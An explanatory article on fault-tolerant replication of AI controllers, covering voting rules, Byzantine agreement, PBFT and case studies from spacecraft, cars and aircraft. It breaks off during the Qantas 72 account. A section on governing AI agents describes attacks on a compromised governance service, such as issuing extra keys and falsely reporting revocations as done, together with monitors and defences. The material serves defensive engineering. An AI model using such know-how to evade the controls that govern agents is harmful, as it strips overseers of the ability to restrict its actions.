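# Replicated AI controllers: how copies agree, disagree, fail and are overridden

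## What a replicated controller is and the ways a copy can fail

An AI controller is a learned system whose outputs become actions on physical equipment, such as pumps and vehicles, or on software infrastructure, such as servers and networks. A replicated AI controller is a set of copies or variants of one such system that receive the same inputs and check one another before any decision takes effect. Each copy or variant is called a replica, and the voter is the component or procedure that turns their outputs into one.

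Replication is meant to keep the controlled system working, or at least to stop it without harm, when a copy goes wrong. The method is much older than machine learning. The Czechoslovak computer SAPO used three-way voting in the 1950s, and the computer that guided the Saturn rockets had three copies of both its logic and its voters. Aircraft designers have relied on replication for decades. In *Fault-Tolerant Avionics*, Hitt and Mulcare (2001) trace the need for it to parts that wear out, environmental stress (vibration, heat, electrical interference) and, above all, design mistakes.

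### Two kinds of AI controller

A learned policy is a trained function that takes in sensor readings and, many times a second, outputs a setting for some physical quantity, such as a steering angle, a valve opening or a pump speed. The software in Tesla's cars is an example. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v15’s ‘Reality View’ has one complaint* (2026) describes a model with 3 billion parameters that outputs driving actions. According to Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026), the company's robotaxis make decisions in milliseconds. Since the output is a number or a short list of numbers, a voter can compare two replicas by subtracting their outputs. A single bad value also tends to do little damage, because the next one replaces it before a heavy vehicle or a large tank of liquid has time to respond.

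A language-model agent, by contrast, runs a language model in a loop with tools. The model receives alerts and logs, writes a command, receives the result and writes the next command. An agent that looks after software infrastructure might add servers to a pool, edit a firewall rule or delete a storage volume. Its decisions take seconds or minutes, which leaves more time for checking, but one wrong command can do permanent harm, such as deleting a database that no later cycle can restore. Comparing the replicas' outputs is also harder. Two replicas may write semantically equivalent commands, which differ in text but have the same effect, and a voter that compares them character by character will wrongly report a disagreement.

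### The pump

Most of what follows uses the example of four replicas, A, B, C and D, that control the cooling of a reactor vessel, a tank in which a chemical reaction gives off heat. Every second, all four receive the same temperature reading, and each proposes a coolant pump speed as a percentage of the pump's maximum. At 80 °C, say, the right speed is 60%. The voter takes the four proposals and sends one figure to the pump.

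A safe state is one the controlled system can stay in without harm while it has no trusted controller. In this plant the safe state is full flow, because the vessel stays cool with the pump at 100% whatever the replicas are doing. The operator still has reasons to avoid full flow, which uses more power and may chill the batch until the reaction stops.

Many systems have no safe state that is so easy to reach. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its designers have to keep some controller working. According to Hitt and Mulcare, automatic landing in bad weather on civil transport aircraft must usually survive any single component failure. Fly-by-wire, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, must typically survive two. For an agent that manages servers, the obvious candidate for a safe state is to make no further changes. This works well enough most of the time,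 but it works badly if the agent halts halfway through moving a database.

### How a replica fails

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. Hitt and Mulcare define a fault as the cause of an error, and an error as the cause of a failure. Suppose electrical interference flips a bit in D's memory, which is a fault. D then computes 10% where it should compute 60%, which is an error. If the pump slows and the vessel overheats, the system has failed. A voter is meant to stop an error from causing a failure.

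A fault can also stay dormant until some event, such as a change of operating mode, triggers it. Hitt and Mulcare call such a fault latent. For example, if D is a variant trained on records with no reading above 95 °C, it may propose sensible speeds for months, then a nonsensical one on the first day the vessel runs hotter. Other faults are temporary. In the studies that Hitt and Mulcare cite, permanent faults account for only a small fraction of detected errors, so a replica that errs in one second may well be healthy in the next.

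The design of a voter depends most on how a faulty replica behaves as seen from outside. The differences are clearest if we assume for now that the pump takes its speed from D alone.

In a crash fault, D stops and sends nothing more. If D controls the pump alone, the pump stays at its last setting, 60%, while the temperature climbs. With a voter and three other replicas, the same crash does little harm because A, B and C keep sending proposals.

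In an omission fault, D keeps running but some of its proposals never arrive. The pump receives 60%, then nothing for four seconds, then 75%. Every figure that arrives is correct, and the pump only lags behind the vessel. The gap alone doesn't show whether D has crashed, has lost a message or is only slow, so a designer has to set a deadline and treat any proposal that misses it as absent.

In a Byzantine fault, D may do anything. It may order 10% as the temperature rises, or swing the pump between 0% and 100%. In the full system, it may also send 60% to A and 10% to B, so that A and B hold conflicting records of what D proposed. A half-broken transmitter can cause such faults by accident, and an attacker who has taken over D can cause them deliberately. A learned controller that sends everyone the same plausible but wrong figure also has a Byzantine fault. An ordinary majority needs 2f +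 1 replicas to tolerate f Byzantine ones, but replicas may need 3f + 1 members because faulty ones can send conflicting messages. This is why the pump has four.

Designers can remove much of this difficulty by making each replica fail-silent, which means that a faulty unit stops sending output and never sends wrong output. D might contain two processors that run the same program on the same reading, with a comparator that cuts the line to the pump whenever their results differ. The flipped bit then affects one processor, the comparator finds a mismatch, and D stops sending output, so the pump never receives the 10%. The rest of the system then has to handle only a crash. The protection covers errors that arise in one processor. If both compute the same wrong speed, the comparator finds no mismatch and the wrong speed goes to the pump.

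### Two replicas and three

Sailors had a rule that a ship should carry one chronometer or three, never two. If two clocks show different times, the navigator knows that one is wrong but can't tell which.

The pump has the same problem if it has only copies A and B. If A proposes 60% and B proposes 10%, comparing them detects an error but cannot correct it, so it is sensible for the voter to order full flow. If a third copy, C, also proposes 60%, A and C outvote B, the pump runs at 60%, and production continues.

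Suppose each replica has a probability of 0.01 of failing on a given day, independently of the others. Two replicas both work on a fraction 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 of days. On the remaining 0.0199, at least one has failed, so the pair may send the pump to full flow on about two days in a hundred, twice as often as a single replica would fail. But a wrong speed reaches the pump only if both replicas fail and their wrong figures match, which has a probability of at most 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Hitt and Mulcare report a definition of reliability as the probability of a correct output, and one of safety as the probability that the output is either correct or detectably wrong. By these definitions, going from one replica to two lowers reliability from 0.99 to 0.9801 and raises safety to at least 0.9999.

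CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, recommends running identical AI components side by side and accepting a result only when they agree. Its design pattern *Homogeneous Redundancy* gives two brake controllers as an example. An operator can review the results that fail this check. CSIRO notes that the extra copies add expense and that reaching consensus takes time.

Tesla's 2019 driving computer was a comparing pair. According to WikiChip's *FSD Chip*, two identical chips received the same sensor data and each formed a plan for the car, which acted once a safety processor found that the plans matched. VentureBeat's *Tesla claims its latest self driving chip is six times more powerful* quotes Elon Musk as promising that any part could fail and the car would keep driving. That is plausible if a chip goes dead, because one plan remains, but much less so if a chip sends a wrong plan, because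 comparison alone cannot show which plan is right. It is unclear how closely current cars follow this design. TeslaMagz's *Tesla AI4 brings two parallel brains to self-driving and Optimus*, from an unofficial site, relays the company's claim that both halves of the newer computer run the same tasks and check each other. UA.News' *Musk says Tesla will not install AI5 chip in cars*, citing the trade site Electrek, describes tasks divided between the two chips and adds that Tesla has not explained how much capacity remains for redundancy.

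With three replicas and a majority vote, the system fails when at least two replicas fail. There are three ways to choose the two that fail while the other works, and one way for all three to fail. If p is the probability that a single replica fails, the majority fails with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.01 the formula gives 0.000297 + 0.000001 = 0.000298, or about 0.0003. A single replica fails on one day in 100, and the majority on roughly one day in 3,400. This slightly overstates the risk, because if two failed replicas propose different wrong speeds, there is no majority and the voter can order full flow. Voting helps only when p is below 0.5. At p = 0.5 the formula gives 0.5, and at higher values the majority fails more often than a single replica.

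Multiplying the replicas' failure probabilities is valid only if the replicas fail independently. A common-mode fault, which is a single cause that makes several replicas fail on the same input, violates this assumption.

The formula also leaves out the voter. A voter that fails with probability 0.001 raises the total failure probability from 0.0003 to about 0.0013, so most of the risk comes from the voter. A voter that fails with probability 0.01 makes the three replicas slightly less reliable than a single replica with no voter. Designers therefore make the voter far simpler than the replicas, or triplicate it, as the builders of the Saturn computer did.

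### Votes, agreement and progress

A majority vote among three replicas, written 2-out-of-3, is one case of an m-out-of-n vote, in which the system takes an action when at least m of its n replicas vote for it. The quorum is the number of matching votes needed to make a decision final, which here is two.

The choice of m determines which mistakes the system tolerates. Suppose any of four replicas can request that the pump switch to full flow. The pump will switch unnecessarily if at least m replicas request it by mistake, and will fail to switch when needed if at least n − m + 1 replicas don't request it. If each replica independently has a 0.01 probability of requesting full flow when it isn't needed, and the same probability of failing to request it when it is, the four possible rules compare as follows.

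| Rule for full flow | Probability of full flow without need | Probability of no full flow when needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1-out-of-4 | 0.039 | 0.00000001 |
| 2-out-of-4 | 0.0006 | 0.000004 |
| 3-out-of-4 | 0.000004 | 0.0006 |
| 4-out-of-4 | 0.00000001 | 0.039 |

Under a 1-out-of-4 rule, one faulty replica can interrupt production at any time by requesting cooling, and under a 4-out-of-4 rule, one dead replica can block the cooling. The 2-out-of-4 and 3-out-of-4 rules tolerate one fault of either kind.

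Instead of relying on a separate voter, replicas can decide among themselves by exchanging messages. Engineers then want two properties, agreement and progress. Agreement means that no two fault-free replicas settle on different decisions. If A settles on 60% and B on 80%, the pump's speed depends on whose command arrives last, and A and B begin the next second with different records of what the pump is doing. Progress means that the replicas eventually reach a decision. The literature on protocols calls agreement "safety" and progress "liveness", though safety in this sense has little to do with whether the vessel overheats.

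Either property is easy to have without the other. Replicas can avoid disagreement by never deciding, or they can always decide by each acting on its own figure at once. The pump needs both properties, and it needs a decision within a second, so a guarantee that the replicas will decide eventually is not enough. A timer can switch the pump to full flow if the replicas have not decided by the deadline. The plant can go without a decision for a while because full flow is a safe state.

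### Two computers in a Waymo car

Alphabet's Waymo runs driverless taxis and has duplicated the computers that drive them. Waymo compares the design to two independent engines. Both halves normally work as one unit, running full workloads in parallel, and if one has a fault, the other takes over and the car keeps driving. Waymo's general page about the driving system describes a more modest arrangement, in which a secondary computer always runs in the background and brings the car to a safe stop if it detects that the primary one has failed. Waymo does not say which vehicles have which arrangement. It says that the two units that track the car's motion cross-check each other, but it does not say that the two computers compare their driving decisions or vote on them.

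Waymo's cars are in service with restrictions. In November 2026 the company announced two recalls and halted driving on US freeways after California barred its cars from freeways in the state, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Each recall appears to cover the whole fleet, which TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* puts at 4,488 vehicles. One recall covers how the cars respond to officers directing traffic by hand, for which Waymo had already finished a software update. The other covers cars that enter closed freeway lanes, for which it was still working on a remedy. Both recalls concern how the driving system handles a situation on the road, not a broken computer, so a second computer with the same software would not have fixed either problem.

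## Reaching one decision when some replicas may lie

Four healthy replicas can disagree if the equipment that supplies their readings sends them different ones. This happened on a Space Shuttle on 13 May 2008, during fuel loading for mission STS-124. According to NASA's *Test Stories*, one of the Shuttle's four main computers disagreed with the other three. Three seconds later a second computer disagreed with the remaining two, which halted the countdown. During troubleshooting the last two also disagreed, so no two computers matched. All four were healthy, and the fault was a cracked diode in a multiplexer/demultiplexer, a unit that passes signals between the computers and the rest of the vehicle. NASASpaceflight's *STS-124* (2008) reported that month that engineers suspected a faulty card in the same unit and that managers had approved a replacement.

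Components other than computers can also have Byzantine faults. A damaged transmitter may put out a voltage halfway between a 0 and a 1, which some receivers read as 0 and others as 1. In *IGOR*, Loveless, Dreslinski and colleagues list such marginal signals among the causes of Byzantine behaviour in aircraft and spacecraft. If the Shuttle had switched off every computer that the others outvoted, it would have lost healthy computers and kept the broken unit. In *Murphy Was an Optimist*, Kevin Driscoll of Honeywell warns that designers call a failure "not credible" when its actual probability is far higher than the requirements allow.

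### The problem

Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described the problem in 1982 with a story about Byzantine generals, who must agree on a plan although some of them may be traitors. For replicas it runs as follows. There are n replicas, of which at most f are faulty, and a faulty one may send anything to anyone, or nothing at all. One replica, the sender, has a figure to pass on. The replicas exchange messages, and each fault-free replica then settles on a figure. Two conditions must hold:

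- Agreement: all fault-free replicas settle on the same figure.
- Validity: if the sender is fault-free, they settle on the figure it sent.

Loveless, Phan and colleagues (2023) state the same conditions in *CrossTalk* for a sensor that reports to several computers. The replicas must also eventually finish, which is called the progress property.

Without validity, the replicas could agree by always settling on 100%. But even when they meet both conditions, they can settle on a bad figure. If a faulty sender sends 10% to everyone, the replicas meet both conditions by settling on 10%. To keep a bad proposal from reaching the pump, each replica takes a turn as sender. All fault-free replicas then hold the same list of proposals and apply the same rule to it, such as picking a figure from the middle.

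### Three replicas are too few

Suppose the plant has only A, B and C, and one may be faulty. Messages are unsigned, but the receiver always knows which replica sent them. A sends its figure to B and C, which then forward what they received to each other. Each row of the table shows what happens when a different replica is faulty.

| Faulty replica | A sends to B | A sends to C | B forwards to C | C forwards to B |
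|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 60% | 60% | 60% | 10% |
| A | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 60% | 10% |

If C is faulty, B receives 60% from A and 10% from C. A is fault-free, so validity requires B to settle on 60%. If A is faulty instead, B receives the same messages, so it cannot distinguish the two cases and settles on 60% again.

C has the same difficulty, because it receives 10% from A and 60% from B whether A or B is faulty. If B is faulty, validity requires C to settle on 10%. C can't tell the two cases apart, so it must also settle on 10% if A is faulty. In that case B orders the pump to run at 60% while C orders 10%, and agreement fails.

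The argument holds however B and C combine their messages. Extra rounds don't help, because a faulty C can keep sending B whatever a fault-free C would have sent if A had given it 10%.

### Four replicas and two rounds

A fourth replica solves the problem. In the protocol that Lamport, Shostak and Pease called Oral Messages, A first sends its figure to B, C and D. Each of B, C and D then forwards the figure it received to the other two. Each now holds three figures and takes the majority, or 100% if there is no majority.

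| Faulty replica | Receiver | From A | Forwarded | Settles on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | B | 60% | 60% by C, 10% by D | 60% |
| D | C | 60% | 60% by B, 95% by D | 60% |
| A | B | 60% | 10% by C, 60% by D | 60% |
| A | C | 10% | 60% by B, 60% by D | 60% |
| A | D | 60% | 60% by B, 10% by C | 60% |

A faulty D can corrupt only one of the three figures that B holds and one of the three that C holds. When A is faulty, the other replicas forward what they received unchanged, so B, C and D all hold the same three figures and reach the same result. If A had sent 60%, 10% and 80%, none of them would find a majority and all would settle on 100%.

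Each replica's proposal takes nine messages, so all four take 36. Each fault-free replica can then choose, for example, the higher of the two middle figures. If at most one replica is faulty, that figure is always within the range of the fault-free proposals. If the proposals are 10%, 60%, 60% and 61%, every fault-free replica picks 60%.

Tolerating two faulty replicas takes seven replicas and three rounds, because the replicas must also forward what others forwarded to them. Michael Fischer and Nancy Lynch proved in 1982 that any deterministic protocol needs at least f + 1 rounds to tolerate f faults.

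Aircraft and spacecraft usually run this exchange on sensor readings before the computers calculate anything. In *IGOR*, Loveless and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the replicas agree on what each sensor reported and select one value, often the middle one. If three thermometers report 80 °C, 81 °C and 300 °C, the replicas use 81 °C. They then run the same program on that value, and the actuator takes a majority vote of their outputs. This works only if identical inputs give identical outputs, which is not always true of learned controllers.

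### Why 3f + 1, and why a quorum of 2f + 1

The same number follows from counting votes. Let q be the quorum. The f faulty replicas may never vote, so the others must be able to form a quorum without them:

q ≤ n − f

It must also be impossible for two different speeds to win a quorum each. Two groups of q replicas, drawn from n, share at least 2q − n members. If they share at least f + 1, at least one shared member is fault-free, and a fault-free replica votes for only one speed. So the second requirement is

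2q − n ≥ f + 1

Putting the largest allowed quorum, n − f, into this inequality gives 2(n − f) − n ≥ f + 1, which simplifies to n ≥ 3f + 1. With exactly 3f + 1 replicas, the upper and lower bounds on q are both 2f + 1, so q must be 2f + 1.

For the pump, f is 1, n is 4 and q is 3. Suppose A, B and D have voted for 60%. A quorum for 10% would need votes from C and at least two of those three. Only one replica can be faulty, so the second quorum cannot form.

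### What signatures change

A digital signature lets a replica prove who wrote a message. With only A, B and C, a faulty C can no longer claim that A sent 10%, because it can't produce A's signature on that figure. If A is faulty and signs both 60% and 10%, B and C forward the signed messages to each other. Both then have proof that A is faulty and settle on 100%.

This depends on B knowing how long to wait before concluding that C has no conflicting message to show. If every message arrives within a known time, 2f + 1 replicas are enough if they sign their messages, as Loveless and colleagues note in *CrossTalk*. Without a known time limit, replicas can't tell a silent replica from a slow one, so they have to go ahead with n − f votes. The quorum calculation then applies whether or not replicas sign their messages.

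| Replicas needed to tolerate f faults | Messages arrive within a known time | No known time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned messages | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 |
| Signed messages | 2f + 1 | 3f + 1 |

Builders of safety-critical systems generally don't trust signatures to constrain a faulty device, according to Loveless and colleagues, who designed IGOR to work without them. The objection is that cryptography makes a forgery improbable but not impossible, whereas Oral Messages is correct whatever a faulty device sends. Speed is not the obstacle, since signing and verifying a 200-byte message with a simple scheme took about 0.01 milliseconds in the *CrossTalk* tests.

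### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance

Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov published Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance (PBFT) in 1999. They designed it for computer services on networks where messages may be late, so it needs 3f + 1 replicas to tolerate f faulty ones. One replica acts as leader, and the others check that it tells them all the same thing. In *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, deVadoss and Artzt (2025) propose using PBFT for AI models and summarise its phases.

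If the thermometer signs its readings, the leader, A, can't invent one. But A could still send the readings in different orders to different replicas, and controllers that remember earlier readings would then end up in different states. The replicas therefore keep a numbered log and agree on each entry.

1. Pre-prepare: A sends B, C and D a proposal that entry 412 is the reading of 80 °C.
2. Prepare: each replica that has accepted no other proposal for entry 412 sends all the others a message confirming this one. A replica that has matching messages from three replicas, counting the leader and itself, holds a certificate. Because quorums overlap, no replica can get a certificate for a different reading under the same leader.
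3. Commit: each replica with a certificate announces it to all the others. Once a replica has three matching announcements, counting its own, it treats the entry as final, calculates 60% and sends that speed to the pump.

The pump acts when two replicas, f + 1, send the same speed, since at least one of them must be fault-free.

The commit phase preserves a decision when the leader changes. Suppose only B holds a certificate when the network starts to delay B's messages. If B acted immediately, A, C and D could move on to a new leader without hearing from B and record a different reading as entry 412. B therefore waits for three announcements, so it knows that at least two fault-free replicas hold the certificate. Any three replicas that later take part in a change of leader must include at least one of those two.

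Each replica starts a timer when it learns that a reading is waiting. If A has crashed or is sending conflicting proposals, the timers run out. The replicas then stop accepting A's proposals and send the next leader, B, signed messages containing any certificates they hold. B collects three of these messages and must re-propose any reading that has a certificate. The others see the same three messages, so they can check that B has dropped nothing. If B is also unresponsive, the timers run out again and C takes over, with a longer timer in case the network was just slow.

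With four replicas, a normal decision takes 3 pre-prepare, 9 prepare and 12 commit messages, or 24 in all. With n replicas, the total is 2n(n − 1), so seven replicas need 84.

### No guaranteed decision by the deadline

PBFT preserves agreement however late messages arrive, but it guarantees a decision only while the network delivers them reasonably quickly. In 1985 Fischer, Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee both agreement and a decision if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one replica may crash.

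The proof uses states in which the outcome could still be 60% or 80%, depending on the order in which messages arrive. At least one starting state must be like this. Starting states can form a row from one where every replica proposes 60% to one where every replica proposes 80%, with one proposal changed at each step. If every starting state had a fixed outcome, two neighbours in the row would have different outcomes despite differing in only one replica's proposal. But that replica may crash before it sends anything. The others would then receive the same messages in both cases and would have to reach the same decision, which contradicts the assumption.

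The replicas can leave an undecided state only when one of them processes a decisive message. The others can't wait indefinitely for that replica, because it may have crashed. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson showed that, with unlucky enough timing, the network can always delay the decisive message until other messages have made it no longer decisive, so the replicas may never decide even though every message eventually arrives.

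In practice such a run of bad luck is very unlikely, and protocols that use random choices avoid it with probability 1. But even those protocols have no guaranteed finishing time, and a controller needs one. Its designers can build a network with known delays, using real-time operating systems and scheduled traffic, as IGOR and CrossTalk assume. Otherwise they have to plan for cycles that end without a decision. For the pump, suppose the leader's timer is 300 milliseconds, and a change of leader and a run of the protocol each take 100. If one leader fails, reaching a decision takes about half a second, which leaves room in a one-second cycle. If the network becomes too slow for the replicas to decide in time, the pump has to go to full flow.

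Replicas can disagree if each enforces the deadline itself, ordering full flow when its own clock reaches that time. A message that arrives near the deadline may reach B just in time and C just too late, so B settles on 60% and C on 100%.

Loveless and colleagues prove a general version of this in *CrossTalk*. When the sensor may send its reading late and the replicas exchange nothing afterwards, no protocol can guarantee both agreement and validity by a fixed time. The reading may reach some replicas before the deadline and others after it, so the sensor looks healthy to some and dead to others. Moving the deadline doesn't help, because the sensor can be later still. Another round of messages solves the problem, because the replicas that received the reading can forward it. For the switch to full flow, though, it is simpler to put the timer in the pump, so that the switch depends on only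 one clock.

### The cost inside a control loop

A few extra milliseconds matter a great deal to a spacecraft that corrects its course 40 times a second, but hardly at all to a pump that changes speed once a second. One round of messages on an aircraft or spacecraft network can take several milliseconds. *IGOR*, by Loveless and colleagues, reports that when replicas agree on readings before calculating, the delay from sensor to actuator is often 1.5 to 2 times as long as in an unreplicated system.

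IGOR runs the control program while the replicas agree on which sensor's reading to use. Each replica runs the program on every sensor's reading in parallel, with one processor core per sensor, then keeps the result for the agreed reading and discards the rest.

IGOR accepts a reading only if at least n − f replicas report having received it. With four replicas that means three, of which at least two are fault-free and have the right result ready. Any fault-free replica without the result gets it from the others while the command is already on its way to the actuator. Without this rule, a faulty thermometer could send 80 °C to B and 90 °C to the others, and an ordinary agreement protocol running alongside the calculations could settle on 80 °C. Only B would then have a result for the agreed reading, and one replica can't outvote a faulty one.

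The team built IGOR into NASA's Core Flight System, software that runs on real spacecraft, and tested it on Raspberry Pi computers with an emulated aircraft network, three sensors and either four or seven replicas. IGOR cut latency by a factor of up to 1.75 compared with the best existing protocols. With four replicas, it was as fast as an unreplicated system whenever the calculation took 10 milliseconds or longer. The researchers also generated random sets of control tasks and counted how many sets could meet all their deadlines. Using IGOR for the tasks that would otherwise have been late multiplied that number by 1.88 for one fault and 3.22 for two.

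They also simulated Ascent Abort-2, a 2019 test in which rockets pulled an Orion capsule away from its launcher. The control loop ran every 25 milliseconds, and its calculations took about 9.6 milliseconds. Oral Messages added 10 milliseconds, so the results of one cycle came too late to affect the next, and the abort tower rocked back and forth. IGOR added no delay.

IGOR's speed requires extra computation. A large neural network may already use all of its processor's capacity, so running it once for each of three sensors could require three times the hardware.

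CrossTalk avoids this by moving agreement into the network. Many aircraft and spacecraft already have two or three parallel copies of their network, and devices send every message over every copy. CrossTalk adds cables between the copies and passes each sensor message from one copy to the next on its way to the replicas. The routes ensure that if one fault-free replica receives a message, every fault-free replica does. The replicas don't need to exchange anything, and 2f + 1 of them are enough even without signatures.

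In return, CrossTalk relies on the assumption that a faulty switch may drop messages but never alters, invents or indefinitely delays them. Manufacturers support this assumption by building each switch with two processors that compare results. The switches also help the replicas handle late sensor readings. A switch stamps each reading with its arrival time, and the replicas accept only readings stamped within a set window. Since they all check the same stamp, they all make the same decision.

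The researchers tested CrossTalk on five small computers with real aircraft network cards, and used a server to imitate some of the switches. When set up to tolerate two faulty replicas, CrossTalk had 1.2 to 1.4 times lower latency than IGOR on a space-capsule network and 1.5 to 1.6 times lower latency on a space-station network. They injected no faults during the measurements because, they said, all the protocols take the same time with or without faults.

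In the Ascent Abort-2 simulation, both systems met the 25-millisecond limit when they were set up to tolerate one faulty replica. When they were set up to tolerate two, IGOR missed the limit by several milliseconds and the capsule separated at an unsafe angle. CrossTalk still met the limit and used nearly two-thirds less processor time. These are good results for conventional flight software, but neither team tried a learned controller.

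### Models as replicas

deVadoss and Artzt would have several AI models receive the same input, propose an action each, and act only once a quorum agrees. They recommend four models to tolerate one faulty one, ideally with different architectures, training data and suppliers. The models could send their answers to a voter, or one could propose an answer for the rest to check, as in PBFT. The paper is a design proposal and reports no experiment.

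Castro and Liskov's replicas agree on what to process, and each then computes the result. In deVadoss and Artzt's design, the replicas agree on the result itself, so each model must check whether another's answer is acceptable. This is easy when the answer is a pump speed, but when the answers are commands in different words, someone has to define when two commands mean the same thing before the models can vote.

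Their quorum for five models is also too low. They assume that one of the five may be faulty and suggest acting once three or four approve. Suppose A and B vote for 60%, and C and D vote for 10%. The faulty model, E, sends a vote for 60% to A and B and a vote for 10% to C and D. Each pair then counts three votes for its own value, so with a quorum of three, A and B would act on 60% while C and D act on 10%. The inequality 2q − n ≥ f + 1 gives q ≥ 3.5, so five models need a quorum of four.

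The larger difficulty is that the proposal assumes the majority is right. In one of its examples, a car has five models. Four identify an object on the road as a plastic bag, the fifth identifies it as a person and votes to brake, and the car drives on. This is the right outcome if the object is a bag, but the protocol would work as designed and reach the same decision if it were a person.

In the theory of Byzantine agreement, a fault-free replica is one that follows the protocol. For the car to be safe, the models outside the faulty set must also be right about the object. Four models that mistake a person for a bag amount to four faults, and five replicas can tolerate only one. deVadoss and Artzt accept that models with a shared bias could "consistently agree on a bad decision". They hope varied designs will make this rare. Whether they do depends on how often different models make the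 same mistake.

The protocols are more convincing against faults that affect one machine. If an attacker takes over the computer that runs D, a quorum prevents D from acting alone or getting A and B to accept different things. deVadoss and Artzt cite the Shuttle's practice of voting off a computer that disagreed as evidence that the approach works. The STS-124 incident is a reason for more caution, because a vote on outputs would have identified healthy computers as faulty when the fault was in their inputs.

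### Replicating the service that governs agents

Byzantine agreement is better suited to services whose decisions follow fixed rules. One example is the Provider, the central service in SAGA, a system for governing AI agents. The Provider registers users and their agents and enforces the owners' rules on which agents may contact each other. If the rules allow a contact, it issues a one-time key. Any fault-free replica with the same records will make the same decision, and that decision will be right if the owner's rules are right.

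*Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) examines what happens if an attacker controls part of the Provider. The researchers carried out 16 attacks. A compromised Provider could, for example, register a user without checking their identity or issue extra keys. It could also discard an owner's request to revoke an agent and report that the request had succeeded.

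SAGA-BFT, the strongest of the proposed defences, keeps 3f + 1 copies of both the Provider's database and the software that applies the rules. This protects the decisions but not the data, because a single compromised replica can still leak what it stores.

For the most common type of request, SAGA-BFT handled about 1% of the traffic that the ordinary version could. The ordinary version's database was also replicated, but it had three copies instead of four and tolerated only crashes. Some of the gap may come from the two versions using different database products. The benchmark replicated only the database, with all the copies on one machine, so a complete SAGA-BFT would probably be slower.

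The delay for a single request looks more acceptable. In a test with agents in Europe and Asia and the Provider in the United States, Laws and colleagues measured about 2.5 seconds for SAGA-BFT and 0.3 seconds for the ordinary version. The language models took between 8 and 34 seconds per task. An agent also doesn't need to contact the Provider for every message, because it uses a key to get a token that covers several requests. So a small company might hardly notice the delay, but a service with millions of agents would need far more hardware.

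The researchers also tested lower-overhead defences that detect attacks without preventing them. With a monitor that compares requests with database changes, the system kept about 95% of its ordinary throughput, and the monitor caught every attack they injected after a short delay. With test requests from users who already know the correct answer, the system kept about 85%. Under either defence, an agent may make a forbidden contact before anyone notices.

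A hybrid version divides users and agents among several Providers and uses Byzantine agreement only for the most sensitive Providers. When one Provider in ten used it, the average delay was about 0.6 seconds, though agents assigned to that Provider still waited the full 2.5 seconds.

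## Comparing outputs that differ without any fault

A vote is simplest when fault-free replicas produce the same output, down to the last bit. Any mismatch then means a fault, and a replica that differs from the majority is faulty. Lala and Harper set out the conditions for this in *Architectural Principles for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications* (1994). The replicas must start in the same state, receive the same inputs in the same order and carry out the same operations. The slowest must also finish within a known time of the fastest, so that the voter can compare outputs at the right moment. The Space Shuttle's main computers worked this way.

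Several ordinary things break these conditions. If the vessel is warming by 2 °C a second and B reads the thermometer 0.2 seconds after A, their readings differ by 0.4 °C. If an alarm arrives while the replicas are calculating, A may handle it before choosing a speed and B after. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so replicas that use one can differ even when their inputs are identical.

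Rounding can also make fault-free replicas disagree, because computers store numbers with limited precision. Suppose two replicas keep three significant digits and add 100, 0.4 and 0.4 in different orders. The first starts from the left, rounds 100.4 to 100, then adds 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. The second adds the two small numbers first, gets a total of 100.8 and rounds it to 101.

### Voting inside a tolerance

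Suppose A, B and C are healthy and propose 61%, 62% and 63%, while D is faulty and proposes 95%. An exact voter finds no two equal figures and orders full flow, although three replicas almost agree. Averaging all four gives 70.25%, so D alone raises the pump setting by about eight points.

Median selection, which again means taking the higher of the two middle figures, avoids both problems. The pump runs at 63%, and would do so even if D proposed 950%.

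Using the median stops D's figure from reaching the pump but doesn't identify D as faulty. To do that, the voter needs a tolerance, the largest difference it accepts as normal. A is 1.5 percentage points from 62.5%, which is halfway between the two middle figures, while B and C are 0.5 points from it and D is 32.5.

| Tolerance | Replicas the voter reports as faulty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | A and D | False alarm about A |
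| 5 points | D | Correct |
| 35 points | None | Missed fault |

A five-point tolerance would miss a fault that made D propose 66%, and it would cause false alarms when the temperature changes quickly. Suppose the controllers add 5 points of speed per degree and read the thermometer up to half a second apart. They agree at a steady temperature, but if the vessel warms by 3 °C a second, their readings may differ by 1.5 °C and their proposals by 7.5 points. The voter may then reject a healthy replica when cooling is most important.

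Lala and Harper describe the same difficulty in aircraft, where healthy computers agree closely in level flight but much less closely in a fast manoeuvre. The F-16 fighter used tolerance voting, and its developers struggled to set thresholds that avoided false alarms without missing real faults. Lala and Harper also cite a test of five voting methods against six kinds of fault, in which no method was fully adequate. They worked at Draper Laboratory, which built computers that vote by exact match, so they were arguing for their own approach, but they are right that no general formula gives the correct tolerance.

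A tolerance also doesn't always sort replicas into clear groups. If three replicas propose 60%, 62% and 64% and the tolerance is 2 points, the first matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first doesn't match the third. A voter that requires three matching votes needs another rule for such cases.

Two healthy thermometers rarely give identical readings, so designers can't avoid tolerances altogether. But they can confine tolerances to the inputs by having the replicas agree on one sensor value before they calculate. In Lala and Harper's design, each computer first discards readings that are out of range or have changed impossibly fast, then selects that value. The computers can then vote on their outputs by looking for exact matches.

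### Qantas flight 72

Input filters of this kind can have serious flaws that years of service do not reveal. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330, Qantas flight 72, was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when it suddenly pitched nose-down, then did so again less than three minutes later. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *In-flight upset* (2011), states that at least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

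The aircraft had three units that each measured its angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. If this angle is too large, the wings can stall, so the flight computers push the nose down. One unit had started to send brief false values, called spikes, of about 50.6° when the true angle was about 2.3°. The other two units worked normally.

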